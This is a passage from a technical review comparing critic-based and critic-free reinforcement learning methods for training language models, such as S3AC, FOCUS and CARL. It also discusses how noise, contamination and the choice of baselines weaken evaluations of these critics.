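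On the single solutions, the critic-based method trailed GRPO by 9.9 points after 100 steps, 11.1 after 200 and 1.7 after 500. With the interpreter, it trailed by 6.0 points after 100 steps but led by 1.4 after 500. Bai and colleagues attribute the slow start to the untrained critic, whose explained variance was about −3 on single solutions and −5 with the interpreter when policy training began.

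This explanation fits the tool task better than it fits single solutions. On single solutions, explained variance reached zero by about step 30, but the method only began to fall behind GRPO around step 50, so a critic that passed EVPO's test was still less useful than a group average. Bai and colleagues suggest that step-level credit has little to distinguish within a single written solution, whereas an episode with tools mixes plans, calls and later mistakes that one final reward can't separate.

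Their remedy is to begin with groups. Li²SAO samples eight responses per prompt and trains the policy with GRPO's credit. Meanwhile, the critic learns to predict each response's reward minus the group's mean. Subtracting the mean stops it from relying on the problem's difficulty, as ordinary critics tend to. For groups of $n$ responses with both right and wrong answers, the best prediction at a prefix is

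$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v-p}{m}, \qquad m = v\,(1-p^{\,n-1}) + (1-v)\,(1-q^{\,n-1})$$

where $v$ is the prefix's value, $p$ is the policy's success rate on the prompt and $q$ is its failure rate. The divisor $m$ is the chance that a group with a response through this prefix ends up with both right and wrong answers. In the integer problem, with $n = 8$ and $p = 0.5$, this gives 0 at the prompt, about +0.35 after the sound first step and about −0.35 after the blunder. The order of the values survives, and their common level disappears.

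Training switches once to single responses, when the critic predicts the centred rewards well enough and ranks at least 65% of right-wrong pairs correctly, or after 150 steps at the latest. After 500 steps, Li²SAO scored 67.0% on single solutions, compared with 63.6% for GRPO and 61.9% for the version without the group phase. With tools, Li²SAO scored 64.6%, GRPO 61.8% and the version without the group phase 63.2%.

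Two parts of the design are odd. The readiness test looks only at the end of each response, where the answer is usually already written, so it doesn't show whether the critic judges earlier steps well. The group phase also teaches the critic to predict 0 at every prompt, so its predictions leave out the problem's difficulty, which a single-response baseline needs. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the centred predictions can't be used directly as true values. The critic has to learn the difficulty after the switch, and the benchmark results suggest that it does so without much damage.

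### A short GRPO run on terminal tasks

T1, which Tencent researchers released in September 2026, works in a Linux terminal and can make 300 or more tool calls per task. Each task has its own tests, and the reward, given only at the end, is the number of tests passed divided by 20. Yang and colleagues trained T1 with PPO at λ = 1, using one attempt per task and a critic already trained for a full pass over another set of 14,601 tasks.

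GRPO was tried before the final choice of PPO, with the same tasks, reward and hardware. Its training reward showed no trend. On the 89 held-out tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model went from 49.4% before training to 51.7% (46 tasks) at both step 10 and step 20. PPO reached 56.2% at step 10, stayed between 55.1% and 57.3% until step 60, and peaked at 64.0% at step 110.

Yang and colleagues attribute GRPO's result partly to groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, because the model learns nothing from them. Their own reward should make such groups less common, since two failed attempts can pass different numbers of tests. They also cite the smaller variety of tasks in each batch and the wait for the slowest attempt. With independent attempts, they could launch 560 at a time and train on the first 512 to finish, which saves time but discards some of the hardest tasks. Cutting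 off a group's slowest attempts would spoil the comparison that GRPO depends on.

At step 10, PPO led GRPO by four tasks, only slightly more than the variation Yang and colleagues saw between evaluations of the same model. They scored GRPO at just two checkpoints, long before PPO made its largest later gains, and PPO benefited from its critic's earlier training. The team could reasonably choose PPO based on this run, since each batch took hundreds of hours of computing in test environments, but the run is weak evidence that GRPO would have failed with more training.

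T1's reward also makes the critic's first job unusually important. The training tasks have a median of 4 tests and a maximum of about 35, so a complete solution can earn 0.2 on one task and 1.75 on another. A baseline that ignored the task would work very poorly. The critic's explained variance is high, between 0.71 and 0.86, but this may mostly reflect the size of each task, so it is poor evidence that the critic can distinguish good commands from bad ones.

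### S3AC from 1.5 to 397 billion parameters

*S3AC*, from October 2026, provides the largest comparison. It pretrains its critic on responses from policies of different strengths, because a critic pretrained only on the starting policy's responses gets few long, correct examples and could easily learn to associate length with failure. When the 35-billion-parameter starting policy wrote more than 24,000 tokens, only 5.0% of its answers were right, compared with 61.8% late in training.

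This critic predicted rewards better early in training, and the policy trained with it ended at 80.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 79.9% for the policy whose critic was trained only on the starting policy. But the first critic also learned from five times as many responses, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

The other changes concern the critic's new output layer. At 35 billion parameters, this layer had only 2,048 of them but produced over 99% of the gradient's squared norm during the first ten pretraining updates. Standard training limits the gradient's overall norm, so the output layer's large gradient also shrinks the update to the rest of the network. S3AC starts the layer with smaller weights and raises the limit from 1 to 10. The smaller weights cut the early loss from 0.72 to 0.45. Raising the limit reduced the share of updates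 it affected from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the final loss was the same, so the higher limit may not matter much.

During reinforcement learning, the critic has five times the policy's learning rate and takes two passes over each batch. The table compares the complete method with critic-free training, with results averaged over each model's own benchmarks. For groups of responses, the baseline is GRPO-X, an updated GRPO. For single responses, the baselines are REINFORCE++ and FlashREINFORCE, which compare each reward with statistics for the whole batch.

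| Model | Responses per prompt | Critic-free (%) | S3AC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 16 | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 8 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Intern-S2-397B | 8 | 85.1 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | 40.4 and 36.0 | 43.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 1 | 25.0 and 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 1 | 70.4 and 67.4 | 80.9 |

S3AC's gains were small at 1.5 billion parameters, where FlashREINFORCE outperformed it on one model. At 397 billion, S3AC led on all five benchmarks. At 35 billion with single responses, both critic-free methods improved at first and then got worse, so their scores in the table come from early checkpoints.

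Part of the lead comes from a different use of the critic. Before generating anything, S3AC combines the critic's prediction for each prompt with the prompt's past results, and favours those with an estimated success rate near 50%. If the estimate is $\hat p$, it accepts a prompt with probability

$$a = a_{\min} + (1-a_{\min})\,4\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

With the usual minimum of 0.3, it accepts every prompt at 50% but only about 55% of prompts at 10%. At 35 billion parameters with groups, this selection raised the score from 79.0% to 80.5%, about a third of the lead over GRPO-X. With single responses and a smaller batch, it raised the score from 74.4% to 76.9%. The 397-billion-parameter run didn't use it, so that 2.2-point lead owes nothing to prompt selection. (The setups still differed in one other way, because GRPO-X had an additional control on the randomness of its output.)

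S3AC doesn't test how much these results vary between training runs. It also leaves out multi-turn agents, where a critic's second function should matter most.

### More samples where the critic is likely to be wrong

Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, combine a critic with VinePPO's extra continuations on agent tasks. Their agents periodically compress the history of an episode into a shorter account, and each stretch between two compressions counts as a step. At each boundary, the method can restart the agent and sample what happens next. It then mixes the critic's prediction with the mean result $\bar G$ of $n$ continuations:

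$$\tilde V = \frac{\kappa V_\phi + n\bar G}{\kappa + n}$$

The experiments use κ = 1, which gives the critic's prediction the same weight as one continuation. Each step's credit is the change in $\tilde V$, and the sampled results also train the critic.

Sampling everywhere would take too much compute, so FOCUS estimates where another continuation would reduce the error most. Suppose the critic predicts 0.9 at a boundary and one continuation from there has finished. Under the paper's formula, another sample is about 15 times as valuable if that continuation failed as if it succeeded.

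With a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and the same generation budget for every method, FOCUS scored 55.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of multi-step research, compared with 48.2% for GRPO and 46.6% for VinePPO. On legal reasoning, FOCUS scored 56.5%, GRPO 52.4% and VinePPO 49.4%. The 90% confidence intervals for FOCUS's lead over GRPO exclude zero on both tasks. The intervals for the difference between FOCUS and GRPO include zero on finding the right file in a code repository, and on legal reasoning with a 27-billion-parameter model.

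VinePPO did worse than GRPO here, although it had won on short mathematical solutions. Sampling alone was evidently not the best use of a limited budget on long tasks. FOCUS, which uses a critic and chooses where to sample, does better, but the main comparison doesn't include an ordinary PPO run, so it doesn't show how much the critic contributes without the extra samples.

### Better baselines or better credit for steps

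Most of the large gains in these papers come from comparisons that test the first job more than the second. With single responses, S3AC beats methods that don't adjust for the prompt by ten points. Its lead over GRPO-X, which uses a prompt-specific average, is about four points, or 2.6 without prompt selection. SAO also leads GRPO with masking by about four points, but each SAO batch covers 128 prompts, compared with 16 for GRPO.

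The settings also make credit depend mainly on the outcome, so a critic that can't rank individual steps does less damage. T1 uses λ = 1, where the critic only reduces noise. SAO and S3AC use VAPO's length-adaptive λ but set α to 1.5 instead of 0.05. The final reward then keeps about half of its weight at the first token of a long response, compared with two billionths under VAPO.

The explained variance of S3AC's critic was 0.67 near the end of the 35-billion-parameter run with single responses and 0.37 in the run with groups. The group run discards prompts on which all responses succeed or all fail, so the remaining prompts probably differ less in difficulty. Much of the variance the critic explained in the single-response run may therefore have come from differences in prompt difficulty.

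Some of the benefit of learned critics seems to come from estimating values within the response. At 397 billion parameters, S3AC beat a method that already had a good prompt baseline. SAO did better with token-level values than with turn-level ones, and FOCUS credits each step only with a change in estimated value. The case is strongest for agents, because one command or search can abruptly change their chance of success, and the environment's replies make that change easier to see.

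To separate the two jobs, a developer could take a trained critic and use its prediction for the prompt as the baseline at every token, leaving everything else the same. SPPO's single prompt value beat token-level PPO on mathematics, but neither SAO nor S3AC reports the equivalent test. If most of the gain remained, developers could replace these very large critics with much smaller models that read only the prompt.

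### What large models report using

Critic-free training is still more common in published reports. *S3AC* cites 2026 reports on Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 and Intern-S2-Preview as examples. The main exception is GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active per token. Hou and colleagues report that its training for agent tasks used SAO. The developers of the strongest closed models don't publish enough detail to show whether they use critics.

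## What the evaluations can and cannot show

Researchers judge critics by several measures, including how well the predictions fit final rewards and how much the trained policy improves. A critic can do well on one measure and poorly on another, so a paper's conclusion depends heavily on which measure the researchers used.

### What each test detects

The cheapest tests compare a critic's predictions with final outcomes. Explained variance does this with the formula

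$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - \hat V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

where $\hat V$ is the prediction. The *Brier score* is the mean squared error of predicted probabilities:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat V_i - R_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. With $V$ as the true value, the expected score splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat V - V)^2] + \mathbb{E}[V(1-V)]$$

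A critic's Brier score combines the critic's own error with randomness in the outcomes, which no critic can remove. Unlike explained variance, it penalises predictions that are all too high by the same amount. On prefixes from which the policy usually failed, the squared-error critic in *Start Classifying* scored 0.296, which is worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5.

A critic is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the prefixes to which it assigns a value of 0.7 lead to success. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort predictions into bins and average the gaps between predicted and actual success rates. In the remaining tests, they compare predictions with Monte Carlo values, check whether the critic ranks alternative steps correctly, and measure benchmark scores after training.

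The next table shows the results of these tests on the invented policy from earlier. Its average success rate is 80% or 20%, depending on the problem, and moves up or down by 10 percentage points within a response. The flat critic predicts only the average success rate for each problem.

| Test | Perfect critic | Flat critic | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.40 | 0.36 | Whether the critic knows more than the problem's difficulty |
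| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.16 | The same |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | Whether it separates any two prefixes of one problem |
| Mean absolute error against true values | 0 | 0.10 | Whether the errors fall on the decisive steps |
| Picking the better of two steps | 100% | 50% | Whether training can use the information |
| Benchmark gain after training | – | – | Whether better credit for steps caused the gain |

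Calibration is the easiest test to misread, because a critic that gives every step of a solution the same value can still be perfectly calibrated. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, report that pretraining a critic on selected examples cut its calibration error from 0.238 to 0.043. They measured this before the model had taken any step, so the result shows that the critic learned which questions the model could answer.

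Even a critic that ranks steps well may not help much. At λ = 1 it can only reduce noise, and the policy may start producing kinds of text that the critic ranks badly.

### Noise in the reference values

Monte Carlo values contain sampling error too. With $n$ continuations from a prefix of value $V$, the standard error is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/n}$, which is largest at $V = 0.5$. The table applies this formula to four of the studies described earlier.

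| Study | Continuations | Standard error at 0.5 | Mean absolute error of a perfect critic | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, value benchmark | 20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Shan and colleagues, ranking test | 32 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Wang and colleagues, TPPO | 128 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Kazemnejad and colleagues, VinePPO | 256 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

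In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the PPO critic had a mean absolute error of 0.161 on unseen data, compared with 0.164 for the average reward of 40 responses. Even a perfect critic would have had an error of up to about 0.09, so the PPO critic achieved at most 4% of the possible improvement over that average. Numca, with an error of 0.136, achieved up to 37%, which makes it look considerably better than the raw errors do.

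The critic may have gained its lead of 0.003 by estimating each problem's difficulty slightly better than an average of 40 responses does, without using any information about individual steps. That average has a standard error of up to 0.08, and by a rough calculation, replacing it with the problem's exact success rate would lower the error by about 0.01, which is more than the whole lead.

Squared errors would make such comparisons cleaner because sampling noise adds the same $V(1-V)/n$ to every method's squared error at a given prefix. Researchers can estimate that amount from the samples and subtract it.

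Noise in the reference values also limits scores on ranking tests. If two steps differ in value by 0.05, reference values estimated from 32 continuations each will rank them correctly only about 66% of the time, so a perfect critic would be marked wrong the other 34%. GenAC's critic, which reasons in text before scoring, chose the better of two segments 71.1% of the time, and this may be closer to the highest achievable score than it seems.

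Restarting from a prefix can introduce its own error. Zhang notes that feeding text back into a model doesn't restore the exact state of the original run, such as its stored intermediate computations, and cites work showing that this adds noise to token-level credit. Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much they differ. Restarting an agent also requires restoring its environment. If something missing from the text influenced both the agent's action and the result, it may be impossible to tell from logs alone even whether the action helped or hurt.

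### Why sign accuracy stays near 50%

PPO critics' predictions moved in the same direction as the measured values only about half the time. Part of the reason is that most steps barely change the value. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, prove that, on average over a prompt's responses, the squared changes in value add up to a fixed total:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(V_{t+1}-V_t)^2\right] = V_0(1-V_0)$$

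Here $V_0$ is the value at the prompt. The result holds because true values drift neither up nor down on average. This makes the changes uncorrelated with each other, so their variances add up to the variance of the final reward.

The total can't exceed 0.25. If it were spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, the typical change would be at most 0.016 per token. In practice, a few tokens account for much of the total. In correct responses from Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhao and colleagues found half of it in the 10% of tokens where the model was most uncertain about what to write next.

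When the true change in value is small, the sign of the measured change is partly random. With 128 continuations at each end of an interval and values near 0.5, the measured change has the correct sign 63% of the time if the true change is 0.02, so a perfect critic would score 63% on such intervals. It would score 95% if the true change were 0.1.

Wang and colleagues try to remove the least reliable cases by computing a signal-to-noise ratio for each interval:

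$$\text{SNR} = \frac{|M_b - M_a|}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_a^2 + \text{SE}_b^2}}$$

Here $M_a$ and $M_b$ are the Monte Carlo values at the two ends of the interval, and $\text{SE}_a$ and $\text{SE}_b$ are their standard errors. A threshold of 0 removes only intervals with no measured change, while a threshold of 1 also removes intervals where the change is smaller than one standard error.

The stricter filter still lets noise through. If the true value didn't change, the measured change would exceed one standard error about 32% of the time. The filter is also lenient near 0 and 1, where a change from 0 to 2 successes out of 128 is enough to pass.

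Noise is still unlikely to explain the whole result. Between 60% and 69% of the intervals with a measured change passed the stricter filter, about twice what noise alone would produce in the middle of the range. So many intervals contained real changes, and a critic that recognised them should have scored well above the standard critic's 51%.

A better test would weight each interval by the size of its change, so that catching one fall of 0.9 counts for more than missing several changes of 0.02. Shorter intervals would also help. Each of Wang and colleagues' intervals covers a tenth of a response, so a rise and a fall within one interval can cancel out.

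### Small benchmarks and few training runs

AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model solved every problem half the time, its score from a single attempt at each would have a standard error of 9 points. Averaging 32 attempts per problem reduces this to 1.6 points, and the 256 attempts in *Start Classifying* reduce it to 0.6. More attempts don't make up for the small number of problems or show how the result would change if the researchers retrained the model.

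Results can vary widely between training runs. CreditFilter is a critic-free method that gives more credit to tokens where the model was uncertain. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base three times each with CreditFilter and DAPO, changing only the order of the training problems between runs.

| Accuracy (%), mean ± standard deviation over three runs | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
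| DAPO | 78.3 ± 10.7 | 22.1 ± 5.0 | 16.7 ± 3.2 |
| CreditFilter | 86.0 ± 2.5 | 32.6 ± 4.2 | 25.8 ± 3.5 |

With a standard deviation of 5 points, two DAPO runs would typically differ by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 with no change in the method. Many of the gains reported for new critics are no larger than that and come from one run per method. CreditFilter's lead on AIME is probably real, because its worst run beat DAPO's best in both years. Its 7.7-point lead on MATH-500 is less certain, because it is only about 1.2 standard errors.

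Results vary less between runs in other setups. VAPO's three runs peaked within about a point of each other, and Kumar and colleagues' main results usually varied by less than a point across three seeds, with 500 questions per benchmark. A researcher can't know how much a setup varies without measuring it.

Confidence intervals don't always cover variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues calculated intervals for TPPO's critic measurements by resampling responses while keeping the problems and trained models fixed. These intervals show how precisely the researchers measured those particular models, so results from a second training run could fall outside them.

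### Models that improve under random rewards

Much of the evidence on critics comes from Qwen models solving mathematics problems. A 2025 experiment raised doubts about this combination by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

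One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also points to memorisation on MATH-500. On LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved only marginally, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

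Prompt format also affects scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that adding the official chat template sharply reduced the accuracy of the Qwen base models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it already had without the template.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a third explanation, that under random rewards, PPO-style clipping mainly changes how varied the model's output is. A more confident model can then score higher without having learned anything from the rewards. Others object that the bias from clipping is too small to cause this, and report gains on models outside the Qwen family.

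*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The outcome depended strongly on whether the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem. The paper suggests that this instruction can elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* still leaves the question open.

These findings weaken comparisons with an untrained model more than comparisons between critics. If two methods train the same model on the same true rewards, both should benefit from memorisation or a corrected format. But a new critic can change how often clipping applies and how quickly the output loses variety, which could raise scores without assigning credit to steps more accurately. Researchers could test this by training with each critic on random rewards. If the new critic still scored higher,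 little of its lead would come from credit assignment.

Some results are less exposed to these problems. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO on DeepSeekMath and RhoMath, and Setlur and colleagues tested progress rewards on Gemma. The main experiment in *Start Classifying* used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but its classification critic led by 5.2 points on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, and by only 0.9 on AIME 2024. Memorisation would more likely have produced a larger lead on AIME 2024.

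### Baselines, checkpoints and compute

A new method's lead over a baseline also depends on how well the researchers trained that baseline. CARL, by Kumar and colleagues, trains Qwen2.5 models to use a search engine and a calculator. It splits each episode at the points where the model calls a tool or reads the result, and credits each segment with the change in a critic's prediction. CARL carefully warms up its critic before it starts training the policy.

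With a seven-billion-parameter model, CARL scored 47.9% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts. PPO scored 37.5% without a warm-up, close to its published result of 37.0%. When PPO's critic was pretrained with the same warm-up as CARL's, it scored 42.8%, which cut CARL's lead from 10.4 points to 5.1. Comparing CARL only with the published baseline would have attributed the improvement from critic pretraining to segment-level credit. *Start Classifying* also strengthened its PPO baseline, adding critic pretraining, group sampling and two of DAPO's changes, so its gains are over a stronger baseline than standard PPO.

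Reporting the best checkpoint can also inflate a score. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each evaluation has a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. A method with noisier training gains more from this. Chen and colleagues avoid most of the inflation by choosing checkpoints on separate validation problems, but any best-checkpoint rule can hide a later collapse. Zhao and colleagues instead average three checkpoints, chosen in advance, from the end of training.

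Matching compute is harder because it can mean equal training steps, responses, tokens or hours. At equal steps, CreditFilter trained on 2.1 times as many tokens as DAPO because its responses were longer, although Zhao and colleagues report that CreditFilter still led at equal tokens. For CARL's seven-billion-parameter model, preparing the critic took about 420 GPU-hours, slightly more than the 400 used for the reinforcement learning that followed. The PPO baseline received the same preparation, but GRPO has no critic to prepare, so its comparison with CARL leaves out roughly half of CARL's compute.

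### Varying only the credit within a response

The most useful missing experiment would keep the starting policy, data, rewards and compute the same and change only how credit varies within each response. At λ = 1, the credit for a token splits into two parts:

$$R - V_\phi(s_t) = (R - \bar V) + (\bar V - V_\phi(s_t))$$

where $\bar V$ is the critic's average prediction over the response. *VETTA* (2026), a method that combines turn-level and token-level credit for agents, uses a similar split. The outcome appears only in the first part, which is the same for every token. All the differences between tokens come from the critic, so researchers can alter them without touching the outcome.

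The experiment would train a policy with each of these versions of the critic's values:

- **Intact:** the predictions as they are.
- **Averaged:** $\bar V$ at every token.
- **Shuffled:** the same predictions in random order within the response.
- **Borrowed:** $\bar V$ plus the deviations from another response at the same relative position. This keeps any general trend with position but removes information about the actual steps.
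- **Prompt only:** the prediction for the prompt at every token.
- **Sampled:** Monte Carlo values, on responses short enough to make this affordable, to show how much accurate credit could achieve.

If the intact critic did no better than the borrowed one, its advantage would come from position and length. If the intact critic did no better than the prompt-only version, developers could use a critic that needs much less compute.

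The prompt-only version is also needed because averaging and shuffling can themselves do harm. An average over the whole response includes predictions made after the current token, so it depends on what the model wrote. In the integer problem, suppose the value is 0.5 at the prompt, 0.9 after the sound first step, and then either 1 after a correct list or 0.1 after the blunder. The correct list should get 0.9 more credit than the blunder. With averaged values, the baseline is 0.8 for the correct list and 0.5 for the blunder, so the expected credits are +0.2 and −0.4, which differ by 0.6 instead of 0.9. An intact critic could therefore outperform the averaged version partly because averaging biases the update.

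The experiment should test both λ = 1 and lower values. It would need several model families and test problems newer than the models. It might also need many training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% probability takes about 28 runs per version. If the standard deviation is 1 point, three or four runs per version would probably be enough.

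### The nearest experiments so far

Kumar and colleagues come closest with a learned critic. They changed how CARL assigned credit but kept its tools, training data and critic warm-up procedure. They used a three-billion-parameter model, ran each setting three times and averaged the scores over five benchmarks.

| Credit | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Each segment separately, λ = 0 | 48.0 |
| Each segment separately, λ = 0.1 | 48.1 |
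| Each segment separately, λ = 0.5 | 44.8 |
| Each segment separately, λ = 1 | 40.9 |
| Each token separately, λ = 0.95 | 40.4 |
| Search query and reading of its result merged, λ = 0 | 46.0 |
| Same number of segments, cut at line breaks, λ = 0 | 43.6 |
| Same number of segments, cut at random, λ = 0 | 42.2 |

The fall of about seven points from λ = 0 to λ = 1 is far larger than the variation between runs. Credit at λ = 0 depends mostly on the critic, so the critic's predictions were probably informative. The results for the other cuts suggest that where the critic makes its predictions also matters. However, raising λ to 1 also increases the total credit in episodes with many segments. Testing a shuffled critic would measure more directly how much of the gain depends on crediting the right segments.

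Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, did test averaged and shuffled weights, but without a critic. Their method, OVC, weights tokens by comparing the model's internal representations in better and worse responses to questions about images. On an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 60.42% with uniform credit and 62.72% with OVC. It was 61.16% when every token received its response's average weight, and 59.85% when the weights were shuffled within each response. Removing the token-level differences therefore eliminated about two thirds of OVC's gain, and assigning the weights to the wrong tokens was worse than using uniform credit. These gaps are small enough that variation between training runs could account for some of them.

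Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test of CreditFilter, assigning its weights to random tokens. The random-token version scored 1 to 4 points above DAPO on the three benchmarks, compared with 5 to 10 points for the full method. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap on any one benchmark is uncertain, but the full method led on all three.

Finer credit from a critic can also make results worse. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trained an agent with one advantage for each response it wrote, then replaced this with a separate GAE estimate for each token and left the rest of training unchanged. Average success on 512 test tasks fell from 54.4% to 50.1%, with losses of almost eight points on coding and research tasks. SAO found the opposite on mathematics with a Python tool, where token-level credit beat turn-level credit. In both cases the differences in credit between tokens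 came from the critic, and neither experiment measured whether they were accurate.
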